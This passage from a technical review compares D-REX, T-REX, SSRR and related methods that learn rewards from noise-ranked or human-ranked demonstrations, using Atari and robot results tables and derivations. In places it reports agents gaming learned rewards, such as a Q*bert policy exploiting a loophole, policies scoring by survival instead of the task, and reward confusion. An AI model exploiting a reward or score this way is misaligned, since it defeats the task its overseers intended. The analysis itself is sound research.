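| Beam Rider | 1,524.0 | 2,216.0 | 7,220.0 | 1,268.6 | 1,778.0 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59.0 | 94.7 | 29.8 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134.0 | 247.9 | 83.4 | 62.4 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14.0 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −3.4 |
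| Q\*bert | 770.0 | 850.0 | 22,543.8 | 1,013.8 | 737.5 |
| Seaquest | 524.0 | 720.0 | 801.0 | 530.0 | 554.0 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930.0 | 1,122.5 | 426.5 | 364.8 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. The gain in HalfCheetah is especially interesting because the clone's return was only −115.9, far below that of the single demonstration it was copying. A reward learned from the clone's runs still produced a policy with a return of 972.9. The reward network could learn from runs that were all poor, as long as they were in roughly the right order.

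In Pong, the clone scored 8.6, already better than the average demonstration, but training on the learned reward gave D-REX a score of −9.5. In Hopper, GAIL beat both D-REX and the best demonstration without using any ranking. D-REX's Hopper scores also varied widely, with an average of 2,072 and a standard deviation of 1,574.

Brown and colleagues report an average gain of 39% over the best demonstration on Atari, leaving out Q\*bert, where the policy exploited a loophole. This average counts Pong as a loss of 168%, a percentage that means little because Pong scores can be negative. Without Pong, the average gain in the other five games is 81%, mostly because the score in Beam Rider more than tripled.

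In Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Q\*bert and Seaquest, even the worst of D-REX's 20 trials scored higher than the best demonstration. In Breakout, for instance, its lowest score was 62 and the best demonstration scored 59. The improvement in these games doesn't depend on a few lucky trials, though it may still depend on choosing the best training run.

A later replication without this selection was less successful. Li, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, reran D-REX on six of the games with their own demonstrations and averaged three training runs. D-REX beat the average demonstration in five games but the best one in only three. It narrowly missed the best demonstration in Seaquest (773 against 780) and Space Invaders (806 against 880), and narrowly beat it in Breakout (234 against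 230). Li and colleagues were testing a rival method, so they had little reason to tune D-REX carefully. Even so, D-REX seems to beat the average demonstration more dependably than the best one.

### Does the amount of noise matter?

D-REX uses the noise levels only to rank runs. In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) argue that this discards useful information and distorts the reward.

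Their argument starts with three runs whose noise levels are $\eta_1 < \eta_2 < \eta_3$ and whose predicted returns are $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$. If $r_1$ and $r_3$ are fixed, only two terms of the ranking loss depend on the middle return:

$$\ln\left(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}\right) + \ln\left(1+e^{-(r_2-r_3)}\right)$$

Raising $r_2$ increases the first term at the rate $1/(1+e^{r_1-r_2})$ and reduces the second at the rate $1/(1+e^{r_2-r_3})$. The two rates balance when $r_1-r_2$ equals $r_2-r_3$, so the loss is lowest at

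$$r_2 = \frac{r_1+r_3}{2}$$

With $r_1 = 4$ and $r_3 = 0$, the two terms add up to 0.25 when $r_2$ is 2 and to 0.66 when $r_2$ is 3.9. The noise levels don't appear in the formula, so runs with 0%, 1% and 100% noise get the same spacing as runs with 0%, 50% and 100%, even though a run with 1% noise is probably almost as good as one with none.

Chen and colleagues are right that the loss ignores how much noise a run contains, but the theorem applies less widely than they suggest. With four runs the returns are not evenly spaced, so using three does lose generality, contrary to what they say. If the loss includes all pairs of the four runs and the outer returns are 3 and 0, the gaps that minimise it are 0.82, 1.36 and 0.82. The outer returns aren't fixed in practice either, because stretching the whole scale lowers the loss. A real network also can't set each run's return independently. Runs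 with 0% and 1% noise pass through nearly the same states, so their predicted returns will be close even if spacing them further apart would lower the loss.

Chen and colleagues then measured how returns fall as noise increases. They trained agents to convergence in five Atari games and five robot tasks, using three reinforcement learning algorithms, and added noise to the trained policies. Most of the curves had a similar shape. Small amounts of noise did little harm, then performance dropped steeply, and beyond a certain point more noise made little further difference. A *sigmoid*, or S-shaped curve, describes this with four parameters:

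$$\sigma(\eta) = \frac{c}{1+e^{-k(\eta-x_0)}} + y_0$$

Here $c$ sets the height of the drop, $x_0$ its position, $k$ its steepness and direction, and $y_0$ the level at the bottom. With $c = 100$, $k = -10$, $x_0 = 0.3$ and $y_0 = 0$, the return is 95 without noise, 50 at a noise level of 0.3 and 5 at 0.6.

They report an average $R^2$ of 0.996 for the sigmoid and 0.812 for the spacing they attribute to D-REX, where 1 is a perfect fit. The comparison is less convincing for Atari, where they measured only five noise levels, because a curve with four adjustable parameters can often fit five points closely. The good fit is more meaningful for the robots, where they measured 20 levels. The policies were also fully trained, not cloned from weak demonstrators.

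### Self-Supervised Reward Regression

To use this curve without knowing the true reward, Chen and colleagues developed *Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (SSRR), which has three phases:

1. Run *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL) on the demonstrations. This method is similar to GAIL, but the network that distinguishes the demonstrator from the policy also contains a reward function. AIRL therefore yields both a first policy and a first reward. Run this policy at several noise levels and score the runs with the first reward.
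2. Fit a sigmoid to these scores. The curve smooths out irregularities in the first reward and gives a target return for each noise level.
3. Train a new reward network so that its total over each run matches the target for that run's noise level, then train a final policy on this reward.

For runs $\tau_i$ with noise levels $\eta_i$, the loss in the third phase is the average of

$$\left(\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau_i}\hat{R}(s,a) - \sigma(\eta_i)\right)^2$$

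If the curve gives a target of 95 for a clean run and 94 for one with 1% noise, the network learns that the two runs are nearly equal in quality, which a ranking can't show. A clip from a run gets a share of that run's target in proportion to the clip's length.

The first reward is reliable mainly for behaviour like that of the policy AIRL trained, and the noisy runs can be quite different. Chen and colleagues therefore also developed Noisy-AIRL, which adds noise to the policy during adversarial training so that the reward function is trained on more kinds of states. It weights the noisy examples to correct for how the noise changes the frequency of each action.

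They tested SSRR and D-REX on three simulated robots, giving both methods the same noisy runs from three sources. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and true returns over five sets of runs.

| Source of the noisy runs | Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | D-REX | 0.845 | −0.023 | 0.621 |
| Behavioural cloning | SSRR | 0.883 | −0.050 | 0.649 |
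| AIRL | D-REX | 0.895 | 0.797 | 0.335 |
| AIRL | SSRR | 0.917 | 0.813 | 0.615 |
| Noisy-AIRL | D-REX | 0.860 | 0.880 | 0.199 |
| Noisy-AIRL | SSRR | 0.941 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

The first row is the original D-REX and the last is the full SSRR method. SSRR's advantage is large, but much of it comes from the better runs. In Hopper, replacing the cloned runs with Noisy-AIRL runs raised D-REX's correlation from −0.023 to 0.880, and SSRR's curve then added only 0.06. On the cloned runs, the two methods are close for all three robots. The curve makes a clear difference only in Ant, where SSRR beats D-REX by 0.28 on AIRL runs and by 0.77 on Noisy-AIRL runs.

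Hopper's near-zero correlation with cloned runs may also reflect a change in the task. A standard Hopper run ends when the robot falls, so better runs last longer, and even a constant reward would correlate well with the true return. Chen and colleagues turned off this rule for Hopper and Ant, which makes their test harder and more informative.

The final policies followed the same pattern:

| Robot | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
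|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 1,130 | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,157 | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

Both methods beat the best demonstration for every robot. But for each method, Chen and colleagues trained the policy on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward, which a real user couldn't do. When Li and colleagues reran SSRR from demonstrations of similar quality, they got average returns of 1,991 in HalfCheetah and 1,477 in Hopper. These still beat the best demonstrations, but by much less.

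### Topspin on a real robot

Chen and colleagues also taught a Sawyer robot arm to play a topspin stroke in table tennis. A person guided the arm by hand through five weak strokes that barely cleared the net. Chen and colleagues added smooth disturbances to each joint's speed, because random actions at every step would have made the arm's movement jerky. They used nine levels of noise, from no disturbances to eight.

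The SSRR policy returned the ball in 75% of attempts, compared with 20% for the AIRL policy. In ten successful strokes, the ball averaged 162 pixels per second in the camera image, 32% faster than the 123 in the demonstrations. AIRL's strokes averaged 107, so imitation alone did not make the ball faster.

Chen and colleagues also claim 40% more topspin. They measured spin by how fast the ball accelerated downwards, because topspin makes it dip. This acceleration rose from 319 to 364 pixels per second squared, an increase of only 14%. Gravity and air drag also affect the figure, so the part due to spin may have grown by more than 14%. It would have grown by 40% if the other forces accounted for about 208 of the original 319. They don't report such a calculation, so the measured 14% is the safer number.

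The experiment is valuable because a person gave the demonstrations and a physical robot did better than the average demonstration. But it was small, with five demonstrations and one type of stroke, and the comparison did not include D-REX.

### Which curve to use

In *Aux-AIRL*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021), including D-REX co-inventor Scott Niekum, tested which parts of SSRR are necessary. They removed the curve and trained the new reward directly on the scores from AIRL's reward. The HalfCheetah policies then had returns between −334 and −248, compared with 1,085 for the demonstrations, and the Hopper policies didn't beat their demonstrations either. SSRR therefore needs the information from the noise levels.

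They then replaced the sigmoid with other decreasing curves. In one set of experiments, they fitted each curve to AIRL's scores, as SSRR does. In another, run only on HalfCheetah, they chose the parameters by hand. The table gives average returns over three runs.

| Curve | Hopper, fitted | HalfCheetah, fitted | HalfCheetah, chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1,917 | 1,149 | 3,376 |
| Linear | 2,447 | 821 | 4,947 |
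| Quadratic | 1,630 | 775 | 2,521 |
| Exponential | 2,529 | 476 | 2,046 |

The sigmoid was not clearly better than the others, and for HalfCheetah every hand-chosen curve beat its fitted version. The highest return came from the line $1-\eta$, which makes the return fall evenly with noise. Chen and colleagues criticised this kind of spacing in D-REX. Cui and colleagues conclude that the essential constraint is "noisier is worse", and that the exact shape of the curve matters little. This conclusion and D-REX's good results from better runs in Hopper suggest that the missing noise amounts were not D-REX's main problem.

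The results varied too much for three runs per setting to rank the curves. On HalfCheetah, the fitted sigmoid gave returns of 1,727, 2,419 and −699. The learned rewards had correlations of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.97 with the true reward, so the reward in the failed run looked as good as the others by this measure.

Cui and colleagues then built the constraint into AIRL by adding a loss that widens the gap in predicted performance between policies with less noise and policies with more. This replaces SSRR's separate phases with one. The new method scored 2,192 in HalfCheetah and 1,454 in Hopper, compared with 1,873 and 1,189 for ordinary AIRL. The gains are modest, and Cui and colleagues point out that both tasks reward running faster, so it is easy to see what doing better than the demonstrations would mean.

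### Other ways to make a policy worse

Random actions produce only one kind of bad behaviour. In *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, a follow-up to SSRR, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) point out that noise added while the robot is idle does little harm. A random policy also isn't the worst possible one. Random actions leave HalfCheetah roughly where it started, whereas a policy that runs backwards does much worse. Adding noise to a clone that runs forwards rarely makes it run backwards.

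They tried three ways of weakening the training to produce bad policies: training AIRL on 1, 3, 6 or 10 demonstrations, using networks with one to five layers, and increasing a penalty on the size of the network's weights, which pushes many of them to zero. For each, they then used SSRR's curve, with the degree of weakening in place of the noise level.

The weight penalty worked best in HalfCheetah. Its learned reward had a correlation of 0.996 with the true reward, and its policy had a return of 8,022, compared with 1,246 for the best demonstration. Smaller networks also led to a good policy, with a return of 4,968, but using fewer demonstrations gave a policy that reached only 573. In Ant, all three versions had returns between 944 and 956, well below the best demonstration's 1,559. Chen and colleagues compare these results with SSRR's returns of 2,853 and 3,944, but those figures are identical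 to the ones in the 2020 paper, which used different demonstrations.

In Ant, policies trained with a weight penalty of strength 1 or 100 performed well, but the one trained at 10 acted randomly, so the assumed order was wrong in the middle. Adding random actions can make a single policy worse gradually, whereas weakening a policy through training requires a new run for each level, and that run may fail for unrelated reasons. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single way of making policies worse is likely to be best for every task.

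### Learning from the gap between noise levels

Li and colleagues keep D-REX's cloned policy and ranking loss, and add a second loss that uses the size of the difference in noise. They assume that the gap between two runs' returns is proportional to how differently the policies that produced them act. For two noisy versions of one clone with continuous actions, they take the difference between the policies to be the gap between their noise levels. Policies with 20% and 30% noise are then 0.1 apart, and policies with 20% and 80% noise are 0.6 apart.

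They support the assumption with a theorem that bounds the gap in expected returns by $2r_{max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest distance between the policies, where $r_{max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value. An upper bound can't show that the gap and the distance are proportional, since two very different policies may have equal returns. The bound is also very loose. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount is 0.99, returns can't differ by more than 200, but the bound is 20,000 times the distance. It only limits the gap further when the policies are less than 0.01 apart, and the closest noise levels in the experiments were 0.05 apart.

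However, the method doesn't force returns to match the noise gaps, so it can tolerate some error in the assumption. The network turns each clip into a list of numbers, and the second loss makes these lists similar for clips with similar noise levels and different for clips with distant ones. The ranking loss trains the network to give higher returns to clips with less noise. Li and colleagues also use a *transformer*, the kind of network behind language models, so that the reward in one state can depend on the rest of the clip.

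The full method beat the best demonstration in five of six Atari games and on both robots, averaged over three training runs. Its returns were 4,956 in HalfCheetah and 2,073 in Hopper, compared with 1,724 and 1,316 for D-REX. For the robots, most of the gain came from the noise gaps. Without the second loss, returns fell to 1,898 and 1,421, only slightly above D-REX.

In Atari, the transformer was often more important than the noise gaps. In Pong, it raised the score from D-REX's 1.3 to 19.8 without the gaps, and adding them reduced the score to 17.8. The average demonstration scored 15.3 and the best 20. The same kind of ranking worked in Pong with a different network, so ranking by noise did not make D-REX's failure there unavoidable. The noise gaps did raise the score from 818 to 995 in Seaquest and from 1,388 to 1,641 in Space Invaders.

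### Noise as a test for reward code

More recent work also uses noise to check reward functions that a language model writes. *PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a description of the task and asks for five candidate reward functions in Python. It compares them without running the robot, using one expert trajectory and a large set of unlabelled recordings. Noise also has a use in imitation learning that doesn't involve ranking. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), for example, adds it to widen the training data.

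They create 10,000 noisy copies of the expert trajectory by adding small random numbers to its recorded observations and actions. Each reward function then gets a score between 0 and 1, which is the average of two shares. The first is the share of unlabelled recordings that the function rates no higher than the expert, and the second is the share of noisy copies that it rates lower than the expert, with a small tolerance in both cases. If the shares are 90% and 70%, the score is 0.8. The language model then examines the functions with the highest and lowest scores, explains the difference and writes improved versions. The best function labels all the recordings with rewards for offline reinforcement learning.

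Sun and colleagues cite D-REX as a source for the noisy copies, but they add the noise at a different stage. D-REX runs the noisy policy, so its mistakes have consequences, such as a robot falling over. Sun and colleagues add noise to a finished recording, so the robot in a noisy copy still completes the task, with slight jitter in the recorded numbers. A reward function that only penalises large actions would pass this half of the test almost every time, because random noise increases the average squared size of the actions. The comparison with the unlabelled recordings therefore has to exclude such functions.

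On nine standard datasets for simulated running and hopping, policies trained on the generated rewards scored an average of 80.5, compared with 76.9 for the same algorithm with the true reward and 51.9 for behavioural cloning. With a different offline algorithm, they beat the best trajectory in each of the three HalfCheetah datasets, by 54.3 to 45.0 in the clearest case. Policies trained on the true reward also did this, so the offline algorithm accounts for part of the improvement.

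These results don't show how much the noisy copies contributed, because the main experiments vary the language model and the number of rounds of revision but always keep both halves of the score. The language model's instructions also state the objective and explain what each observation means, which is information D-REX didn't have. One round of revision was best for running and hopping, and two for the harder maze tasks. Performance declined after that, and Sun and colleagues suggest that further rounds may start to exploit the score instead of improving the reward.

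## Noise-generated rankings against human rankings

D-REX ranks demonstrations by the amount of noise instead of by human judgment. To test the effect of this change, an experiment should keep the demonstrations fixed, change only the ranking, and train a policy from each version. In the T-REX paper, Brown and colleagues did this with three imperfect rankings: one made by crowd workers, one that followed the order in which a learning agent produced its attempts, and one with deliberate errors. None was generated from noise, but the experiments show how accurate a ranking has to be to substitute for a perfect judge's.

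### Rankings by crowd workers

Brown and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge the 12 demonstrations for each Atari game in their main experiments. The workers saw two videos side by side with a short description of the game's goal, then chose the better performance or answered "Not Sure". Each pair received six answers, and the most common answer became its label. Brown and colleagues dropped a pair if the vote was tied or "Not Sure" won, which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs in each game.

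The table compares the remaining labels with the true scores. The last column shows whether the policy trained on them beat the best demonstration.

| Game | Correct pairs | Wrong pairs | Accuracy | Beat the best demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 52 | 7 | 88.1% | Yes |
| Space Invaders | 50 | 9 | 84.7% | Yes |
| Seaquest | 45 | 11 | 80.4% | Yes |
| Pong | 43 | 11 | 79.6% | No |
| Hero | 45 | 13 | 77.6% | No |
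| Q\*bert | 44 | 14 | 75.9% | Yes |
| Beam Rider | 34 | 20 | 63.0% | Yes |
| Enduro | 34 | 24 | 58.6% | No |

The paper's main text gives an accuracy range of 63% to 88%, which leaves out Enduro, the game with the least accurate labels and the clearest failure. T-REX scored 587 on Enduro with the true ranking and 0.03 with the workers' ranking. The workers ordered 34 of 58 Enduro pairs correctly, and random guesses would do at least that well about 12% of the time, so their labels may have contained no information.

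In Pong, the score fell from −2 to −13, still slightly above the average demonstration. T-REX failed in Hero even with a perfect ranking, so the result there can't be used to judge the workers. In the other five games, T-REX did about as well with the workers' ranking as with the true one. The score dropped by 12% in Seaquest, rose by 14% in Breakout and doubled in Q\*bert. Each score comes from the best of three training runs, so differences like those in Seaquest and Breakout could easily be due to chance.

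Brown and colleagues regard these accuracies as a worst case, because the workers had not given the demonstrations themselves and some may have clicked at random to finish sooner. This is plausible, but they did not test whether demonstrators rank their own attempts more accurately.

### How much of the score needs a ranking

T-REX did surprisingly well in Beam Rider, given that more than a third of the pairs were in the wrong order. A baseline from the D-REX paper suggests an explanation. Brown and colleagues trained a policy with a reward of 1 for every step, so that it learned only to keep the game going. It scored 5,584 in Beam Rider, compared with 3,457 for T-REX with the workers' ranking. T-REX's Atari rewards are always positive, so its policies can also gain by surviving, even when the ranking is poor.

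The survival policy beat T-REX's best demonstration in five of the seven games that both papers cover (Beam Rider, Breakout, Pong, Q\*bert and Space Invaders). T-REX with the workers' ranking also beat it in five. Beating the best demonstration is therefore weak evidence that a ranking was useful. The scores are more informative. In Breakout, for example, the survival policy scored 69 and T-REX with the workers' ranking scored 253.

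Enduro and Seaquest are the best tests, because an episode in these games can last even if the player does nothing. The survival policy scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest. With the workers' rankings, T-REX reached 655 in Seaquest, where 80% of the labels were correct, but failed in Enduro, where 59% were correct. Two games are too few to establish an accuracy threshold, but they suggest that label accuracy matters more than the five successes imply.

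### Ranking by time

A learner usually improves with practice, so the order of its attempts provides a ranking without human labels. Brown and colleagues ranked the demonstrations for their three simulated robots by when PPO had produced them during training, with later attempts above earlier ones. The table gives the distance travelled.

| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, time order |
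|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.52 | 46.90 | 51.39 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 44.98 | 61.56 | 54.90 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.87 | 143.40 | 154.67 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.70 | 15.13 | 10.66 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.40 | 10.10 | 11.41 |
| Hopper 3 | 7.95 | 15.80 | 11.17 |
| Ant 1 | 1.56 | 4.93 | 5.55 |
| Ant 2 | 54.64 | 7.34 | 1.28 |

Policies trained with time-ordered demonstrations beat the best demonstration in the same seven settings as those trained with the true ranking, and they did better than the true-ranking policies in four of the eight. Time order was less reliable, though. In the third HalfCheetah stage, its results had a standard deviation of 57, compared with 4 for the true ranking. In the first and third Hopper stages, its policies covered about 30% less distance than the true-ranking policies. Brown and colleagues write that the time-ordered policies beat both imitation methods everywhere except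 in the second Ant stage, but their figures show another exception in the third Hopper stage, where GAIL covered a distance of 12.63 without any ranking.

Brown and colleagues also used the true reward to select the demonstrations. For each stage, they took the runs with the lowest true returns, then ordered them by time. Someone without the true reward would have to use all the attempts from some period of practice.

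Brown argues in his dissertation that behaviour during learning should contain information about the reward, and illustrates this with *Q-learning*, where each update moves an action's estimated return $Q$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the latest evidence. An observer who could see the estimates before and after an update could solve for the reward:

$$R(s) = \frac{Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)}{\alpha} + Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',a')$$

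If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the discount is 0.9, the estimate rises from 2.0 to 2.3 and the best estimate in the next state is 3, the reward must have been 0.3/0.1 + 2.0 − 0.9 × 3, or 2.3. An observer normally sees only the learner's actions, so T-REX must rely on the much weaker assumption that later attempts are better on average.

Brown suggests applying this to people. Many studies give participants practice rounds before recording their demonstrations, and he argues that researchers should keep the practice attempts because they show how the task can go wrong. Time order would correctly rank the mug operator's three attempts, since each was better than the one before. But people also get tired, experiment and have lucky early attempts, so their later attempts may not be better, and the evidence for time order comes only from PPO.

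### Rankings with deliberate errors

In the third experiment, Brown and colleagues started with the correct order of the nine demonstrations from the first Hopper stage and repeatedly swapped random neighbours. They measured the noise as the share of all pairs in the wrong order, and averaged nine runs at each noise level. Performance declined gradually, and T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the 36 pairs, or about five pairs.

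This is a mild test because swapping neighbours mostly confuses demonstrations with nearly equal returns, which does little harm. A crowd worker, by contrast, can rank a terrible game above a good one. Swapping also leaves a consistent order, while majority votes can form a loop in which $A$ beats $B$, $B$ beats $C$ and $C$ beats $A$. Hopper is a forgiving task too, since GAIL beat its best demonstration without a ranking. The 15% figure therefore doesn't carry over to other tasks. In Pong, about 20% of the workers' labels were wrong, and the policy did much worse than with the true ranking.

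In the earlier Breakout example, correctly ranked games led to a reward of 0.98 for breaking a brick. If a random 20% of game pairs are ranked in the wrong order, the reward falls to 0.56. At Enduro's error rate of 41%, it falls to 0.16. The reward is still positive on average, but with only 58 pairs, chance can easily make it negative. Cutting more clips from the same games doesn't help, because every clip from a misranked pair of games gets the same wrong label.

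### Three rankings side by side

The next table adds D-REX and the survival policy for the seven games that both papers used. The two T-REX columns use the same demonstrations, and D-REX uses a different set.

| Game | Best demonstration, T-REX | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowd ranking | Best demonstration, D-REX | D-REX | Survival reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 3,457.2 | 2,216 | 7,220.0 | 5,583.5 |
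| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 253.2 | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 0.03 | 134 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −13.0 | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 66,082 | 850 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.8 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 655.3 | 720 | 801.0 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 1,005.3 | 930 | 1,122.5 | 624 |

The table doesn't show whether noise or people provide the better ranking, because the two methods used different demonstrations. D-REX's best demonstration was better in every game, and D-REX also had more training clips and recordings of a player doing nothing. The winner also depends on the measure. D-REX scored higher than crowd-ranked T-REX in five of the seven games, but crowd-ranked T-REX did better in four when each method's score is compared with its own best demonstration.

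In Enduro, D-REX succeeded with clips of 50 to 200 frames, whereas T-REX scored no points with short clips and needed nearly complete games. One possible reason is that D-REX spreads its random actions evenly over a run, so most clips from a noisy run are noisy too. A whole game's rank is a much weaker guide to the quality of any one clip. If this explanation is right, noise labels have an advantage over human rankings of full recordings even when both rankings are correct, but neither paper tests this.

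### Errors that more labels can fix

More workers help when their mistakes are independent. If each worker has a 70% chance of judging a pair correctly, the majority of six votes, with ties discarded, is right 91% of the time. But if a pair is misleading, perhaps because the worse player's game looks more exciting, each worker might have only a 40% chance of being right. The majority is then right only 25% of the time, so voting makes the label less accurate than a single worker's.

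*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) tests a robot learning method with error-prone simulated judges adapted from those in B-Pref (Lee and colleagues, 2021). Slips reverse 10% of labels in one condition and 20% in another. Other errors come from short-sightedness, which gives the end of a clip more weight than the beginning. The simulated judges can also skip a question or call a tie. Other judges can outvote one who slips, but most people watching the same video may be short-sighted in the same way.

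Noise labels also contain random error, since a noisy run can turn out better than a clean one by chance. D-REX can reduce this error by running the clone more often, which is much cheaper than hiring people. Collecting six human answers for each of D-REX's 4,000 Atari pairs would take 24,000 judgements for each game.

But all 4,000 labels depend on the assumption that less random behaviour is better. More runs can show more precisely what happens at each noise level, but they can't correct the order of the levels. If the clone is stuck and a random action would free it, more runs only add labels with the same mistake. *Imitating the Imperfect* makes a similar objection, arguing without experimental evidence that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains. Brown and colleagues' plots show average performance falling nearly steadily with noise in their tasks, but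 the paper does not report how often noise ranked individual pairs incorrectly.

### Two ways to hand over a knife

Suppose a robot learns to hand a person a knife from an operator's many demonstrations. The operator offers the handle in half of them and the blade in the other half, equally smoothly and quickly. Most people would prefer the handle, and a judge could express this by comparing two recordings.

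Noise can't express it. Say the clone without noise offers the handle in 45% of runs, offers the blade in 45% and drops the knife in 10%. With noise, it offers the handle in 30%, offers the blade in 30% and drops the knife in 40%. Now pair a clean run with a noisy one:

- In 13.5% of pairs, the clean run offers the handle and the noisy run offers the blade, which counts in favour of the handle.
- In another 13.5%, the clean run offers the blade and the noisy run offers the handle, which counts against it.

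The two cancel exactly, so the learned reward is the same for both. Dropping the knife gets a lower reward than delivering it. The clean run delivers the knife and the noisy one drops it in 36% of pairs, and the reverse happens in 6%, so the best-fitting reward gap is $\ln 6$, or 1.79. The robot therefore learns from the ranking to hold on to the knife, but not which way round to offer it.

The problem is worse if the operator always offered the blade. Noise would disrupt this habit, as it would the mug operator's detour, so the learned reward would favour offering the blade. Chen and colleagues cite a list by Kaiser and colleagues of five faults in human demonstrations: unnecessary actions, incorrect actions, unmotivated actions, situations too limited to generalise from, and a wrong intention. Random actions resemble some of the first three, but D-REX would give the highest rank to behaviour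 that faithfully copied a wrong intention.

*Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) tests preferences of this kind on robot arms. A command tells the robot whether to release an object from low or high, and in the centre or a corner. A recogniser learns these preferences from labelled demonstrations and then labels new demonstrations automatically. The resulting policy followed both parts of the command in 93.8% of 160 runs, compared with 42.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Both policies completed the task in 90.6% of runs, so ranking them by task success alone would have produced a tie. With random labels, the robot followed the command in 24.4% of runs, about the rate expected from guessing among four commands. Automatic labels can therefore capture a preference, but here they did so because the recogniser had first learned from demonstrations with preference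 labels.

People may also care about several qualities that conflict. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people compared a real robot's behaviour separately on qualities such as speed, smoothness, cleanliness and whether it damaged the toast. Random actions would probably make most of these worse at once. A noise-generated ranking could then teach a robot that all of them matter, but not how much speed to give up to avoid damaging the toast.

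### When the clone is barely better than random

D-REX needs a clone that chooses better than chance, and its rankings are unreliable if the clone is only slightly better. With four possible actions, a clone that picks the best one 30% of the time makes an average of 35 bad choices in a 50-step clip, while a random policy makes 37.5. Even in this easiest comparison, between no noise and only noise, the random policy makes fewer bad choices in about a quarter of pairs. Between no noise and 25% noise, the order is wrong in about 40% of pairs, similar to the workers' error rate in Enduro. Many more runs could still reveal the small average difference. If the clone does worse than chance, however, the entire ranking is reversed.

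Human rankings, unlike noise-generated ones, don't depend on how well a clone can reproduce the demonstrations. For the mug robot, a weak clone might wave its arm near the table and never grasp anything. Adding noise would then mainly produce a ranking of different kinds of waving. A person could still see that one attempt came closer to the mug, or could rank the operator's original recordings, which show the mug reaching the shelf.

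### Later comparisons

No published experiment seems to have ranked one set of human demonstrations both by human judgement and by noise, then compared the resulting policies on a real robot. Separate experiments have covered parts of this comparison. In the T-REX paper, Brown and colleagues ranked recordings of human players by score, and had human judges rank games played by PPO. Chen and colleagues taught a real robot table tennis from human demonstrations, using only noise labels. They describe collecting human rankings as time-intensive and potentially noisy, but did not compare such rankings with noise labels.

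*Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) comes closest to this comparison. It tests T-REX, which received rankings, against D-REX and SSRR, which generated their own using noise, in three simulated tasks and on a real UR5e robot arm. However, the experimenters hand-crafted the real arm's demonstrations to range from near-optimal to unsuccessful. Such demonstrations are easier to rank than an ordinary user's, so the results don't show how errors in human rankings compare with errors in noise-generated ones.

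Someone who wants to use D-REX can check its assumption by showing a person just 20 random pairs of runs with different noise levels and asking which run in each pair is better. If the person prefers the less noisy run every time, they would probably disagree with fewer than 14% of all such labels (at 95% confidence). This check would miss the problem with the knife, because noise makes both kinds of handover worse. To find it, the person would also have to compare runs with the same amount of noise, which D-REX treats as equal.

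## When the learned reward tracks the wrong thing

Even when a person ranks every demonstration correctly, the resulting policy can be bad. The ranking loss favours any feature that is more common in the better demonstrations, whether or not it made them better. A policy that optimises the learned reward may then produce this feature at the expense of the task. Researchers call the general problem *causal confusion*, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it *reward confusion* when it occurs in reward learning.

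### Bricks or survival

Suppose a learner has three recordings of Breakout, ranked by the number of bricks broken. The recordings show 2 bricks broken in 100 steps, 4 in 200 steps and 6 in 300 steps, so the better games also last longer. The table shows three rewards that fit this ranking and the returns they give to two new policies. One policy plays well, breaking 60 bricks in 1,000 steps. The other never releases the ball and does nothing for 10,000 steps.

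| Reward | The three recordings | Playing well | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per brick | 2, 4, 6 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.02 per step | 2, 4, 6 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.5 per brick and 0.01 per step | 2, 4, 6 | 40 | 100 |

All three rewards have the same loss on every pair of recordings, so the ranking can't distinguish them. The third reward gives half the credit to bricks, but a policy still earns more by doing nothing. In this example, that happens whenever survival gets more than a quarter of the credit. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help, but one long game with no broken bricks, ranked last, would rule out the second and third rewards.

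T-REX compares clips of equal length, so its rankings provide no evidence for or against a constant bonus per step. For example, a bonus of 0.02 per step adds 1 to both returns in any pair of 50-step clips and cancels out of the loss. The bonus still matters a great deal once a policy can affect how long an episode lasts. On Atari, T-REX applies a sigmoid that makes every reward positive, which favours survival.

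### Pong and Q\*bert

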